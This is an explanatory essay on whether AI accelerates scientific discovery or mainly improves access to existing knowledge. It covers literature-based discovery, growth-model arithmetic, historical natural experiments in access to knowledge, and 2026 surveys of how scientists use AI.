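# Does AI speed up scientific discovery, or only access to what is already known?

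## What is the difference between finding knowledge and creating it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help scientific research by finding results that somebody has already published or by producing new ones. Mathematics has clear examples of both. AI systems have found forgotten papers that solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, even though a public list still showed those problems as open. They have also proved statements that no person had managed to prove. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026) that AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics at the start of September 2026. In both cases a mathematician asks a question and gets a correct answer, and the answer alone may not show whether the AI found an existing result or produced a new one.

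Knowledge access means finding, understanding or spreading a result that someone has already established and recorded. Knowledge creation means establishing a result that nobody had established before. Even an original guess does not count as knowledge creation until someone has shown that it is right.

"New" also needs a definition, because people constantly learn things that are new only to them. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) considered only the printed record, not what anyone might privately have thought. (Don Swanson was an information scientist at the University of Chicago, and Neil Smalheiser worked in its medical faculty.) Nobody can establish that an idea never crossed anyone's mind, but one can search for it in print. By that standard, a result is new if the public record does not contain it, whether or not it surprises the user.

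The AI systems in question work differently and raise different doubts. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions, write code and reason through problems. An AI agent is usually a language model running in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a programming environment, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. A specialised prediction model does one job on one kind of data. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins. A correct answer from a language model may be recall, because its training text includes much of the published record. When a protein model predicts a shape that nobody has measured, it cannot be recalling the answer, so the doubt is whether the prediction is right.

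### The stages of research

Research has roughly seven stages, and several of them mix access with creation. Choosing a question requires access to what others have settled, but also a judgement about which gap is worth the effort, which a researcher can't look up. Reading is access. Forming a hypothesis begins creation, but the hypothesis may be false, so new knowledge comes only from testing it by experiment, calculation or proof. Checking the result involves both. Repeating the experiment or going through the proof is creation, because the definition includes showing that the result holds, while searching the literature for an earlier version is access. Publishing adds no new result but lets others find the existing one. Adoption is access for the people who start to use the result, and it often leads them to a new question.

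The first commercial AI tools for science mostly searched and summarised papers. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) criticised developers for putting this work ahead of experiments, and warned that people might mistake retrieval for discovery. They added that AI systems could optimise within a well-defined problem but could not decide which problems mattered. The criticism about retrieval no longer fits mathematics, where models now test ideas themselves by writing proofs, but it remains more relevant in fields where a test requires patients and months of waiting.

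### A scale with five steps

Even within a single stage the border between finding and creating is gradual. Five steps cover most of the ground:

1. Retrieving a stated answer. In 1973 a German journal printed a report by H. Vosgerau that injections of magnesium glutamate had quickly stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Whoever finds that article has retrieved its result.
2. Rediscovery: working out a result independently that turns out to be in print already.
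3. Joining published findings: drawing a conclusion from two or more results that nobody had put together.
4. A new result by known methods. A standard clinical trial of an untried treatment is a typical case, and so is a proof that applies familiar techniques to an unsolved problem.
5. A new method or concept, such as Darwin's natural selection or Einstein's idea that gravity comes from the curvature of spacetime.

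The mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls an example of rediscovery in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). At about eleven, he was trying to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Euler had settled two centuries before, and he started taking differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have differences 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences of those are 12, 18, 24, and one more round gives 6, 6. He found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant sequence, and that the constant is n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 6 for cubes). Mathematicians had long known this, so he added nothing to the public record, but he had plainly done more than look something up.

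That makes an AI's rediscovery hard to classify. It contributes about as much to science as retrieval does, but it is much better evidence of what the system could do on an unsolved problem, if we can rule out that the system was repeating its training text.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Combining published findings is even harder to classify as finding or creating knowledge. The standard example comes from Swanson, who in 1986 introduced the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from the published literature but that nobody has drawn. He attributed these missed conclusions to specialisation. Scientists cope with the growth of the literature by splitting into specialties, each with a literature small enough to follow. The number of possible connections between specialties then grows much faster than the literature itself, and nobody has the job of looking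 for them.

Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers spasm, cutting off the blood. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later tool for this kind of search, he began with the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that deformed less easily than normal. This led him to search the literature on blood factors for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and he found that fish oil in the diet lowers blood viscosity and makes red cells more deformable. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes another link through platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. They clump too readily in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces clumping.

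One set of articles connects A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity), and another connects B to C (Raynaud's), so A might affect C. Swanson found that the articles on fish oil and those on Raynaud's did not cite each other, and that other authors did not cite them together. He took this as a sign that nobody had considered both at once, and proposed that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. Drawing a new conclusion by joining published findings that nobody had connected is now called literature-based discovery.

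The inference is weaker than it looks. High viscosity could be a by-product of the disease, and then lowering it would not help the fingers. The effect of a normal dose could also be too small to matter. Chains through different intermediate factors can even suggest opposite effects. Swanson and Smalheiser describe clinical evidence that the drug indomethacin may protect against Alzheimer's disease, but they also found an indirect link in the literature suggesting that it might make patients' thinking worse. They wrote that their purpose was to point out a connection that deserved investigation, not to "prove" it.

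Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil in a controlled trial and published the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Thirty-two patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. The researchers exposed the patients' fingers to air and to water as cold as 10 °C, and timed how long blood flow took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, meaning the condition without an underlying disease, five of eleven on fish oil no longer had an attack under test conditions that had previously caused one, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit.

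The trial's abstract gives a physiological reason for trying fish oil and does not mention Swanson, so the trial may well have gone ahead without him. Its result still favored his method, and Swanson (1989) presented it as support in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The word "verified" has remained in use, including in a later paper in the field, *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*.

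That word is too strong. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate trials), covered twenty randomised trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's. Three of them tested essential fatty acids, the group that includes the active ingredients of fish oil. It reported no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements, and judged most of the twenty trials to be negative and of poor quality. A more recent review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, still cites the Albany trial when it suggests that fish oil may ease symptoms. Swanson produced a plausible new hypothesis, and one small trial supported it for some patients, but the question stayed open. By the definitions above, his 1986 paper began the process of creating knowledge but did not complete it.

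### When the link was already in print

Swanson's second example is less well known and makes finding and creating knowledge even harder to tell apart. In 1988 he listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. Within eight years, by Swanson and Smalheiser's count, more than a dozen research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or a good response to magnesium supplements. But the direct link was already in print when Swanson joined the two literatures. Vosgerau had reported it in 1973, and Simon had given it six sentences in a 1967 book on magnesium.

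Swanson knew this and said so at the time. He later traced what happened to the early reports in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011). Other authors had cited Vosgerau's article only twice in the fifteen years after it appeared. In the ten years after Swanson's earlier paper, they cited it 14 times and cited two other neglected articles on magnesium and migraine a total of 43 times. All but two of those 57 citing articles also cited Swanson, so he probably revived interest in the neglected work. He guessed that Vosgerau's article was overlooked because nobody in 1973 knew enough about how magnesium could act on migraine, so an isolated report of ten patients gave readers little to build on. The eleven pathways later supplied that explanation.

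One paper thus retrieved a forgotten result, connected separate literatures to explain it, and led to new experiments. Classifying it as only finding or only creating knowledge would leave out part of what it did. Swanson conceded that reviving a neglected finding seems to lack the novelty of "discovery", but he thought its value was hard to dispute.

Swanson counted 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substances in the standard index of medical terms, which makes over 300 million possible pairs to look up. He and Smalheiser wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that took the titles of articles in two literatures, discarded about 5,000 uninformative words, and listed the words that both sets had in common. A person with medical training then had to work out which shared words were meaningful. Language models can take over much of that reading because they handle whole articles rather than matching words in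 titles, but the resulting hypotheses still have to be tested in trials.

Whether combining published findings is enough to establish a new one depends on the field. If one paper proves that P implies Q and another proves that Q implies R, combining them proves that P implies R without an experiment. Few links between findings in medicine are that firm. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists several intermediate cases. Besides undrawn conclusions, the literature may contain an unnoticed refutation of an accepted hypothesis, or many weak pieces of evidence that are strong when combined. A meta-analysis combines such evidence using only published results, and it can establish something that none of the separate trials could.

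### What counts as a discovery

People who agree on all these facts still disagree about what counts as a "discovery". On the most permissive view, a correct new result is enough. This standard is attractive because one can check whether a proof holds and whether the result is already in the literature. But it also admits many worthless results, such as the product of two 100-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) argues that it is easy to produce a correct new finding by chaining a few known facts together, but hard to find an important one, and that researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. On these grounds, it expressed doubt that an AI would produce an indisputable example any time soon. That forecast quickly failed in mathematics, because mathematicians agree that the answer to a famous open problem is important before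 anyone finds it.

Others require explanation as well. Channing and Ghosh define scientific discovery as generating new explanatory understanding of nature, a standard that accurate prediction alone does not meet. One of their examples is a model that predicts the paths of planets very accurately, although the forces it has learned bear little resemblance to Newton's. Many mathematicians take a similar view of their own subject. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians produce "human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). In September 2026 Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems. They object that solving problems was only ever a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, and that producing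 true-or-false verdicts ever faster may destroy the conditions in which ideas develop, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026).

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards of understanding, and even of proof, have changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He sees nothing necessarily wrong with an AI proof that takes many mathematicians to interpret. The two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both want understanding, but they disagree about whether it will follow when the answers arrive first. That depends on how mathematicians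 behave over the next decade or so, and neither side can settle it by defining terms.

The demand for explanation seems too strict as a general rule for science. If magnesium did stop those ten patients' migraines, Vosgerau had found something out, even though nobody could say how the treatment worked.

The most demanding view also requires a community to take up the result. *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science*, from the newsletter Interconnects, draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who described science as the work of a community that slowly extends what it knows. The Fields medallists similarly say that even a correct and original idea from an AI does not come alive until mathematicians develop it and fit it into the rest of the subject. This view is partly right, since a result that nobody reads changes nothing. But uptake depends on fashion, language and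 luck as well as merit, and it can take many years. Counting only adopted results would exclude nearly everything that AI produced in 2026.

The sensible way to measure knowledge creation is to count new results that somebody has shown to hold, and to record explanation and uptake separately, because the three can happen at different times. For magnesium and migraine, the clinical report came in 1973, the proposed mechanisms in 1988, and most of the citations in the following decade.

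## How much new knowledge does faster access produce?

Finding existing results helps people produce new ones. A researcher who spends less time searching has more time for experiments and proofs, and may also choose a better question. So even an AI that never produced a new result could speed up discovery. If saved time is the only benefit, simple arithmetic gives the size of the speedup.

### What saved time can do

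Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 25 go on finding and reading what others have done. A tool that makes this part ten times faster cuts it to 2.5 hours. The project then takes 77.5 hours, and the researcher can finish 100/77.5 = 1.29 times as many projects. In general, if a share s of research time goes on finding things and AI makes that part k times faster, output rises by the factor

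1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from faster hardware. However large k becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − s), which is 1.33 when s is a quarter. Doubling the speed of the work in the other 75 hours gives 100/62.5 = 1.6, so modest help with experiments or proofs can speed up research more than a perfect search engine.

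Speeding up both parts cuts the project to 40 hours, so output rises to 2.5 times its original level. That is more than the product of the two separate gains (1.29 × 1.6 = 2.06). Once the other work takes half as long, searching makes up 40% of the project's time instead of 25%, so a faster search tool saves a larger share of that time.

The formula assumes that researchers put the saved hours back into research, and that an hour of experiment is as productive as before. The second assumption is less likely to hold. A chemist who learns from an old paper that a reaction fails may avoid three wasted months in the laboratory, which can raise the total gain above 1.33. A wrong summary can waste laboratory time and bring the gain below 1.33.

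Economists sometimes combine the stages of research differently. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides the core of research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. It multiplies the productivities of these stages to get the productivity of science. Taken literally, this means that doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles the total. That is reasonable if AI supplies better ideas and the laboratory has room to test them. If the laboratory is full, the time-budget formula is the better guide. Agrawal and colleagues also expect bottlenecks, such as clinical trials, to hold back overall productivity, possibly for a long time.

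### A higher level or faster growth?

A 29% rise in research output sounds like a 29% rise in the rate of progress, and at first it is. Whether it lasts depends on how new knowledge builds on old. A standard equation from the economics of growth, in the tradition of Paul Romer and Charles Jones, makes this precise:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the amount added per year, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. If φ is positive, earlier results make new ones easier to reach. If it is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and each new one takes more work. δ (delta) covers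 everything else that makes researchers productive, including their search tools.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ). When φ is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. Only a growing research workforce can keep the rate steady. If that workforce grows at a rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at λn/(1 − φ). This expression does not contain δ, so a one-off improvement in search tools cannot change the long-run growth rate.

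The 29% improvement does raise the level of knowledge. In the long run, A is proportional to δ raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). With λ = 1, the measured decline in research productivity suggests that 1 − φ is roughly 3 for the American economy as a whole. The stock of knowledge would then be about 9% higher than it would otherwise have been, since 1.29^(1/3) ≈ 1.09.

Knowledge takes decades to reach its new, higher path. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, so that knowledge grows by 1%. The new tool raises knowledge growth to 1.29%, which then slowly falls back towards 1%. The stock of knowledge is about 2.4% above its old path after ten years and about 4.9% above it after twenty-five. Assuming that the first year's faster growth would continue would therefore badly overestimate the long-run gain.

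The conclusion changes if φ equals 1, because A then drops out of the growth rate and a 29% rise in δ makes growth 29% faster permanently. Agrawal and colleagues use this special case, with λ = 1 as well. It is convenient, but it implies that knowledge would grow faster and faster as the number of scientists rose, which is hard to reconcile with falling research productivity.

When φ is below 1, a lasting acceleration needs an input that keeps growing. A better search engine changes δ only once, but AI could provide such an input by joining the research workforce. If AI systems can do a researcher's whole job, L includes them and can grow as fast as companies add computers and improve the software. If n, the growth rate of L, rose from 3% to 30% a year, the same equation would give knowledge growth of 10% a year instead of 1%.

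This difference explains part of the gap between economic forecasts. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise American GDP by at most 0.9% over ten years, with Charles Jones, who explored a scenario in which growth reaches 10% a year. Acemoglu left out changes to the process of science because he thought large ones unlikely within a decade, while Jones asked what would happen if machines produced ideas.

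Jones has since become more cautious. Agrawal and colleagues report that in his 2026 model with Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% after 40, because people still do some of the tasks and improve at them slowly. In related work, he calculated that even unlimited automation of all mental labour, which makes up about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The time-budget formula gives the same answer for s = 1/3, since 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. But in a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. Forecasters therefore need to estimate which tasks AI will take over and when, and they can't determine either from how much faster scientists can read papers.

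### The burden of knowledge

The time-budget formula counts working scientists' hours but not their years of training. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the growth model above) argued in 2009 that scientists need more training as science advances, and called this the burden of knowledge. As Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) summarise the mechanism in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, scientists must absorb more and more to reach the frontier, so they train for longer and work in larger teams. They also cope by specialising narrowly, which Swanson blamed for the connections that nobody had drawn.

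This gives AI a second way to turn faster access into new knowledge. Someone who finishes training at 30 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research, so finishing three years sooner would add almost 9% to that time. A biologist who can get a competent explanation of a statistical method in an afternoon may also manage without a co-author. A survey that asked scientists how many hours they spent searching last week would not measure either gain.

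The burden of knowledge may also be one reason φ is low, since every discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn. If AI shortened training only once, the effect would resemble a rise in δ and raise only the level, not the long-run growth rate. If AI meant that newcomers never had to learn more as the literature grew, φ itself would rise. In the example above, moving φ from −2 to −1 would raise long-run growth from 1% to 1.5% a year. This is an exception to the claim that better access can't change the growth rate, but it requires AI to keep offsetting the growth of the literature. It also requires that people can skip the learning without losing the judgement that came with it, which seems doubtful for at least some of what a doctorate teaches.

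### Would AI make scientists more or less ambitious?

Easier access also changes which questions people choose. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models an AI that fills the gaps between known results but makes no discoveries. If researchers know a drug's effect at 10 mg and 50 mg, this AI can work out the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg.

In the model, every question is a point on a line and its answer is a number. The answers follow a random path along the line, so nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Between two known points a distance X apart, the uncertainty (measured as variance) at a distance d from one of them is d(X − d)/X. For the drug, X is 40, so the uncertainty at 30 mg is 20 × 20/40 = 10. Past the last known point, the uncertainty equals the distance from that point, so at 100 mg it is 50. People who use the knowledge, such as doctors choosing a dose, act only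 when the uncertainty is at most q. The uncertainty is highest in the middle of a gap, where it is X/4, so without AI they can use the whole gap only if X is at most 4q.

Gans then adds the AI, which removes all uncertainty within a certain range. Scientists earn rewards according to how much their discoveries improve other people's decisions, and questions further from existing knowledge take more effort to answer. A scientist who would have worked at a distance of 10 from the nearest known result ignores the AI if it can bridge a gap of only 2. If it can bridge 8, she may stop at 8, because every question in between can then be answered with certainty. If it can bridge 15, she goes further than she would have alone. Gans calls the middle case "working to the AI". He considers even this retreat efficient, because the more modest discovery becomes more useful once the AI has filled the gap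 between it and existing knowledge.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find almost the reverse order. In their model, firms invent by combining ideas and choose how far apart those ideas should be. AI helps most with distant combinations, so at first it encourages radical work. But it also helps competitors, so inventions arrive faster and each one earns monopoly profits for less time before the next replaces it. Under some conditions, firms return to safe, incremental projects once AI does enough of the research.

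The two models give different results mainly because scientists in Gans's model are rewarded for being useful, while firms in Bazzichi and colleagues' model are rewarded for staying ahead of rivals. The first assumption probably fits a university mathematician better, and the second a drug company. Neither model is based on measurements of what researchers do with AI. Gans's premise also quickly became outdated. In 2025 he could cite a prevailing view that language models mostly recombine what they have read, but systems that solve major open problems do more than fill gaps. His model still suits specialised prediction tools that are reliable only near their training data.

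### When scientists lost access

Theory leaves open how much new knowledge depends on access. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control, such as the First World War, changed conditions for some scientists but not others.

From 1914, scientists in the Allied countries (including Britain, France and later the United States) and the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners) largely lost touch with each other. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria and colleagues measured the disruption using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

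The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. It's more likely that scientists didn't know about the new work than that they refused to credit the enemy, because citations to foreign work from before the war didn't show this drop.

Iaria and colleagues then compared 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, according to how much their field and country had relied on the enemy camp's best work. American biochemists had depended heavily on Germany, and 32% of their citations to frontier research went to the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 a field like American biochemistry published 33% fewer papers per scientist in leading journals than one like American biology. Losing access to the top 1% of research, judged by later citations, reduced output about twice as much as losing access to the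 top 3%.

Scientists who had relied on the other camp published fewer papers and also introduced fewer new technical terms, such as "isotope" or "magnetron", and fewer terms that later appeared in patents. Their estimated chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination fell from about one in a thousand per year to about zero. Such papers are so rare that the exact size of the fall deserves little weight, but its direction agrees with the other measures. The most productive scientists lost the most, which suggests that good access and ability reinforce each other.

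War disrupts research in many other ways, which could also explain the result. The result held after adjusting for war deaths, after excluding chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when comparing only fields on the same side. But these other effects are hard to dismiss entirely. Output in the affected fields had not recovered by 1930, although the journals were arriving almost on time by 1927. Scientists who relied on friendly foreign countries seem to have suffered about half as much, but this estimate is too imprecise to separate clearly from either zero or the full effect. Scientists also held only seven large international congresses between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914, so some of the loss must have come from missing conversations.

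For comparison, under the time-budget formula, output falls by a third if finding things takes up a quarter of researchers' time and becomes three times slower. But for months or years, American biochemists could not get the German results at all, however long they searched.

### Cheaper books

By contrast, the Second World War made German science easier for Americans to access. From 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers bid for licences to print exact copies of German scientific books. Prices fell by 25% on average, and sometimes by much more. The price of a set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018).

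Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, tracked citations to these books from 1920 to 1970. American science grew greatly after the war, so a rise in citations alone would be weak evidence that the reprints had an effect. They therefore compared citations by authors writing in English with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages, who benefited less from the American reprints. They also used Swiss books as a control group, because Switzerland was neutral and its publishers kept their copyrights.

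English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67% relative to these comparisons. The percentage is large partly because the starting point was low. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) gives the increase as 0.202 citations per book per year, or about one extra citation per book every five years.

Library records show that by 1956 the reprints had reached both rich and poor libraries, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most among scientists within 25 miles of a library that held a reprint. Patents that used knowledge from the books increased by 15%, and new doctorates in mathematics also rose more near the reprints. The patents and doctorates matter because they normally require some new work, whereas a citation can be made out of courtesy.

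The gain was much larger in mathematics than in chemistry. Biasi and Moser attribute this to equipment, because a mathematician needs little beyond a book, pen and paper, while a chemist with a new book still needs a laboratory. The time-budget formula also predicts a larger gain in mathematics, because access is a larger share of what limits a mathematician.

Easier access doesn't always show up in later research, at least not soon. In an experiment cited by Biasi and Moser, Davis and colleagues (2008) made randomly chosen articles in 11 physiology journals free to read. Scientists downloaded those articles more often but did not cite them more within the first twelve months. A year may be too short to see an effect, since loans of the reprinted German books at Stanford did not peak until around 1955, more than a decade after the programme began.

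### A patent library nearby

Before the internet, an American inventor who wanted to search the full text of patents had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of a few designated libraries. Between 1975 and 1997 the patent office added more of these libraries until every state had at least one. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (2021), Furman, Nagler and Watzinger compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 similar libraries in the same states, which held other government documents.

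In the five years after a patent library opened, inventors within 15 miles filed about 18% more successful patent applications than expected from the comparison areas. Other versions of the calculation estimated increases of between 8% and 20%. The effect faded beyond about 50 miles, and the extra patents did not seem to be of lower quality.

Libraries had to apply to become patent libraries, so they might have applied where invention was about to increase sharply. Furman and colleagues can't fully exclude this, but patenting in the two groups had moved in parallel beforehand, and the order of openings looks haphazard. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got their patent libraries before San Francisco did. Some librarians said the annual training trip to Washington had attracted them to the role.

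Most of the increase in patents linked to the libraries came from patents containing words that were new to the local area but already used in patents elsewhere in the country. Inventors seem to have picked up ideas from other regions and built on them. A patent has to describe something new, so this counts as creation in the legal sense, but much of it was probably the application of known methods to a new case, the fourth step on the scale from retrieval to new concepts. The increase is weaker evidence that access leads to discoveries like those that won Nobel nominations before 1914.

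### The Wikipedia experiment

In the most direct test, *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley paid experts to write articles on scientific topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. They published a randomly chosen half and withheld the rest as a control group. Then they checked whether the language in later journal articles was closer to the published half than to the unpublished half.

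A new Wikipedia article on chemistry was read tens of thousands of times on average and influenced the wording of hundreds of related journal articles. *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* estimates in its summary that this influence accounts for about one in every 830 words in those journal articles. Papers cited in the new Wikipedia articles also received more citations. The effect was strongest in the richest quarter of countries, perhaps because scientists there could read the cited papers in journals their universities paid for.

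Wikipedia is more like an AI summary than a library is, because it condenses results that readers could often have found elsewhere. Thompson and Hanley's trial showed that such summaries change what scientists write. But a change in wording doesn't show that they discovered anything new, since a scientist may borrow a clear phrase without learning anything that affects the experiment. Only about one scientific article in 10,000 cites Wikipedia, so this influence is easily missed, and AI assistants could influence research just as invisibly.

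### How far this history applies to AI

Better access to existing knowledge clearly helps people produce new knowledge. The evidence is strongest for people who lacked important material: biochemists without German journals, mathematicians at poorer universities, and inventors far from a patent collection. Ordinary improvements in access seem to have raised local output by about 10 or 20 percent. The harm from losing access to the best work of a leading scientific country was larger than these gains.

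These figures describe gains relative to a comparison group, so they don't directly measure the progress of science as a whole. Some of the extra citations to reprinted German books, for example, may have replaced citations to other books. Even if every region gained 18% and patents measured new knowledge perfectly, the growth equation with 1 − φ = 3 would imply a long-run increase of about 6% in the level of knowledge.

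Most professional scientists can already get most of the papers they need, so AI may add less by giving them another route to the same documents than a library did in 1945. But Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is now recognising the important papers among millions, rather than obtaining them. Reprints and patent libraries did little to help with that. Language models can help, although their summaries may state errors confidently, a risk that faithful reprints did not carry.

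The larger difference is that AI can also do some of the work in the project's other 75 hours, such as writing code, designing experiments and proving theorems, which a library never could. AI can therefore raise output beyond the limit for search tools, and fast search becomes more valuable as the rest of the work speeds up. The four historical studies cannot measure that effect, because nothing comparable happened in 1914, 1942 or 1975. They do suggest that the gains from better access to existing research will take time to appear. Scientists have adopted AI far faster than libraries bought German books, but they still have to run experiments and publish the results before anyone can count them.

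## Do hours saved and papers published show faster discovery?

Researchers studying AI's effect on science often start with hours saved and papers published because both figures are available quickly. A scientist can say today how much time a chatbot saved last week, while a discovery may take years to make and several more to recognise. But hours saved and papers published can both rise without anyone discovering more.

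### Seven hours a week

In September 2026, researchers at Google, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech estimated how much time AI saves scientists. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data from about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's language model Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. The researchers found that scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for making predictions and for generating or classifying data within their own field.

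Nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. The average reported saving was almost seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this average covers only people who reported a net saving.

The time-budget formula turns this into an upper limit. If 40 hours of work now takes 33, and the scientist uses the other seven equally well, output rises by a factor of 40/33, or about 21%. For someone who works 50 hours a week, the same saving gives 16%. Including the scientists who saved nothing would lower the average further.

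The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and most of the authors work for Google, which sells Gemini. Hall says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey also recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published what looks like a much bigger gain. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and surveyed 251 of them. Those surveyed said ChatGPT let them finish research tasks almost twice as fast, as Xu Yue (2026) reported in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. Both estimates could be right. If AI halves the time for tasks that used to take 14 hours of a 40-hour week, it saves seven hours, and the other 26 hours of work take as long as before.

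We can't tell from the hours alone whether AI helped people find knowledge or create it. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages in the OpenAI data. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. Data analysis was the largest category, at 34% of sessions with the chatbot and 48% with the coding agent Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Analysing the data from an experiment is part of establishing a new result, so some of the time saved was probably on work that creates knowledge. However, the scientists in Anthropic's survey thought developing ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

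### More ideas than experiments

Faster analysis and writing do not speed up physical experiments. In the Google survey, 44% of scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses from 30 a year to 60, the laboratory still tests 20, and its backlog grows by 40 a year instead of 10. It makes more discoveries only if the longer list lets it pick better hypotheses to test.

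Nobody knows yet whether a growing backlog of untested hypotheses means faster discovery. It could mean that AI supplies good ideas faster than laboratories can test them, or only that plausible ideas have become easier to produce. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu said that his team had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

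Anthropic's researchers tried to calculate how much the physical stages of research limit total research output. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of their work, reports that AI with current abilities could roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical stage could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. The researchers present these figures as scenarios based on their assumptions, not as forecasts. Under the simple time-budget formula, a sixteenfold rise is possible only if physical work takes up no more than a sixteenth of research time, which may be true of statistics but is clearly not true of most chemistry.

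Scientists spend some of the time they save on checking AI outputs. In the Google survey, 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours include this checking time, someone who spends a quarter of them checking keeps 5.25 hours, and the maximum gain falls from 21% to 15%. In OpenAI's survey, about 45% said that checking and correcting answers limited the value of AI.

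Checking a result takes more work in some fields than in others. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. That experiment is the slow part of the work, and AI hasn't removed it.

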